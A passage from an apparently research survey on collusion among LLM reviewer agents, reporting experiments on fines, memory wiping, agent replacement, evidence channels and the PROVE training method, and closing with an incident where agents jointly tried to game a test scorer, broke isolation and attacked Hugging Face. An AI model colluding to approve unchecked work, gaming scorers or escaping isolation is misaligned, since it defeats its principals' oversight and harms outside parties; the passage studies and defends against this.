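Most of the contracts in earlier sections change what agents earn, on the assumption that agents will respond to the new payoffs. But agents that remember an earlier contract may keep behaving as they learned to under it. A principal who corrects a bad reward therefore can't assume that the behaviour it produced will stop, and should check what the agents do afterwards.

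It is safer to set the reward correctly before the agents start working together. If it has to change later, the principal should at least tell the agents which behaviour the new fine is for. Forfeited deposits like those Liu and colleagues tested may also work differently on agents that have long profited from collusion, since the simulations don't start with such agents.

In some markets, changing agents' payoffs has worked better than warnings or written bans. Garra tested pairs of pricing agents running DeepSeek-V3.1. Under one version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended with prices above the competitive level. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above that level. Charging the agents for the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that enforced penalties worked better than a written ban. Cahyono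 points out that most earlier tests tried to stop collusion while it was forming, which may be easier than ending it later.

The task also matters. In a small follow-up, five GPT-6-Luna pairs answered questions from a database instead of checking code. Telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended their collusion (one collusive episode in 25), as did the explained fine (one in 20). These results suggest that the persistence of collusion in the main experiment isn't a fixed property of the model.

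### Replacing one agent

If a deal depends on what each partner expects the other to do next, separating the partners should end it. To test this, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a new agent, and stopped the reward. The new agents never approved unsupported work, so no pair colluded. But the agents that kept their memories still approved it in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

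These agents gained nothing by approving, and their new partners weren't approving in return. This supports the view that the agents had come to believe a summary was enough, and weren't just keeping a bargain. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini had approved more often with their old partners (in 88% and 100% of verdicts), so the partner still had some influence.

Collusion came back if the reward continued, because the new agent learned from the feedback to approve the other agent's work, as its predecessor had, and the other agent was already approving in return. The table shows how many pairs approved each other's work at least twice within five episodes.

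| Model | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs where the newcomer ran a different model. A principal that replaces one offender and keeps the old reward may therefore end up with a new offender, and sooner than if it had replaced both agents.

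### Clearing the memory

Wiping both agents' memory when the reward stopped ended collusion in every pair. Cahyono found that deleting only the past messages, only the private notes or only the reasons agents had given for their verdicts did not reliably end collusion. The table shows how often both agents approved afterwards, with the reward stopped in every case.

| What the agents lost | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
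|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The private notes help start the collusion but matter less for sustaining it. An agent may need to write out a justification for its first approval, but it can justify later ones from any record of the earlier episodes. The part of the memory that sustains the collusion differs between models, so a principal can't easily remove that part and leave the rest intact.

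GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on remembering episodes in which approval had earned points. In another small test, after the reward stopped, five pairs could remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 24% of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that, when they could no longer remember any rewarded episodes. Pairs with a full memory colluded in 72% of episodes throughout.

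Clearing the memory as a remedy impairs agents that need it for their work. The remedy is also temporary if the reward stays the same, because the agents can learn the same lesson again. All 15 DeepSeek pairs did so within five episodes.

### Letting the evidence through

The principal can also repair the channel so that the agents can follow the rule and still approve good work. Cahyono told colluding pairs that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agents read the logs and approved the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. This didn't require erasing the agents' memory, or catching or punishing them first.

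This was the most effective remedy in the experiment that let the agents keep their memory. But the cause was easy to find because Shi and colleagues had built it into the game. In a real workplace, a rule might be impossible to follow for reasons nobody has noticed.

A larger channel doesn't guarantee that agents will use it. Luo and colleagues also ran the game using Qwen3.6 with room for the full log. The log reached the reviewer in only half the cases, and agents approved without it in 47.5% of their verdicts.

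Reviewers may also miss defects in the evidence they receive. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two language models files of evidence about work on computer networks. In 24 of the files, the researchers had planted a visible defect, such as outdated data or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 24, along with the six files that had no defects. A simple program rejected all 24 and accepted the six, but it could detect only the four kinds of defect its designers had specified.

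### Training agents to wait for the evidence

The remedies so far change the agents' circumstances. Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6 to follow the rule under the original reward. Their method, PROVE, uses a separate training signal based on whether the log arrived.

| Evidence and verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Full log, right verdict | 1 |
| Full log, wrong verdict | −1 |
| No log, rejects | 0 |
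| No log, approves | −1 |

An agent without the log earns 1 more by rejecting than by approving, whatever the probability p that its partner is right, so the principal doesn't have to estimate p. With the log, a right verdict earns more than an uninformed rejection, so rejecting everything is not an agent's best strategy. The reward also deters joint deviation, since two agents who agree to approve without logs both earn less. They could gain only by passing off a fake log as real.

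PROVE also rewards the other steps that affect the outcome. It scores a message by the average of the two verdicts that follow, so an agent has a reason to send its own log. It scores a private note by the agent's next verdict, and work on the task by whether the answer is correct. After four rounds of training, agents trained without the task reward solved 80.8% of tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents trained with it. The agents trained without it also colluded more, in 25.0% of episodes compared with 8.3%.

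The full training took 12 rounds and 192 short games. Luo and colleagues then tested the model on ten new sequences of tasks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both approve without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that approve without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved, with either size of channel | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| With a larger channel, full log arrives | 50.0% | 58.5% |
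| With a larger channel, verdicts that approve without the log | 47.5% | 33.0% |

The test had 100 episodes, so the first row shows that collusive episodes fell from 65 to one. The training games lasted six episodes, but the agents also kept to the rule in the four episodes after that. The result held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the length of the messages.

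The trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, and they were told this more often than the untrained agents because they rejected more. After such feedback, the untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78% of cases, and the trained agents in 32%. When they wrote one, the untrained agents approved in the next episode 72% of the time, and the trained agents 9%.

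The one collusive episode came after an agent had rejected for seven episodes. It wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", and then did so. Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

### A partner without the training

An agent may have to work with a partner that its principal didn't train. Luo and colleagues paired trained agents with untrained ones. The trained agents approved without the log in 8.5% of their verdicts, while the untrained agents did so in 69.0%, about as often as when paired with each other.

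One trained agent is therefore enough to prevent most mutual approval, but it doesn't change how its partner reviews. A single trained reviewer protects the principal well if the principal requires both approvals before accepting any work. But if each agent's approval is enough to release the other's work, the trained agent's work still goes through mostly unchecked, and the principal would have to route important work to the trained reviewer or train both agents.

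### What the training leaves unsolved

When the channel is too small for the evidence, agents that follow the rule reject correct work. In the ten-sequence test, the trained agents rejected 189 pieces of work, of which 164 were correct. A principal who wants to use good work still has to provide a way to send the evidence.

Agents trained with PROVE also remained poor at finding errors. Overall, they rejected 70.4% of incorrect work, up from 25.0%, but most of that improvement came from rejecting everything that arrived without a log. In the games with a larger channel, the reported rates imply that they approved 15 of 28 incorrect pieces, compared with 18 of 26 before training.

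Luo and colleagues tested only one game, with two agents at a time. Their training suits rules that a program can check, such as approving code only after it passes its tests. It doesn't cover cases where judging the evidence takes expertise, such as deciding whether a report's argument is sound. Even in the game, the automatic check was somewhat too strict. It counted some approvals as unsupported even though they followed a complete log, because the log's text format was slightly different.

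The trained model also colluded less than any of the ten models in the original experiment. But those models had no training in this game, so the comparison shows how training can affect collusion here, not which model is more trustworthy in other settings.

A company that can't train the model it rents could use the same table as a contract, giving agents points for verdicts backed by evidence. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, because their agents saw only the original reward. Cahyono's results suggest some caution if the agents have colluded before, though fresh agents might respond well.

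The evidence also has to come from a source the agents can't alter. Otherwise, paying for evidence gives two agents a reason to fake it together. Luo and colleagues suggest that the software tools could sign their own output, or that the system could keep logs that agents can add to but not edit.

Agents have already worked together against a check outside these games, in the Hugging Face incident that Nakamura and colleagues cite. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents on an internal cybersecurity test together tried to make its scorer pass impossible tasks, which many of them had been given by mistake. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*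 (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. It lists among the causes that the agents had no safe way to give up on hard tasks. The agents' scores did not improve, partly because they had misunderstood how the scorer worked. METR cautions that its investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records, and that the data missed a small part of the activity.
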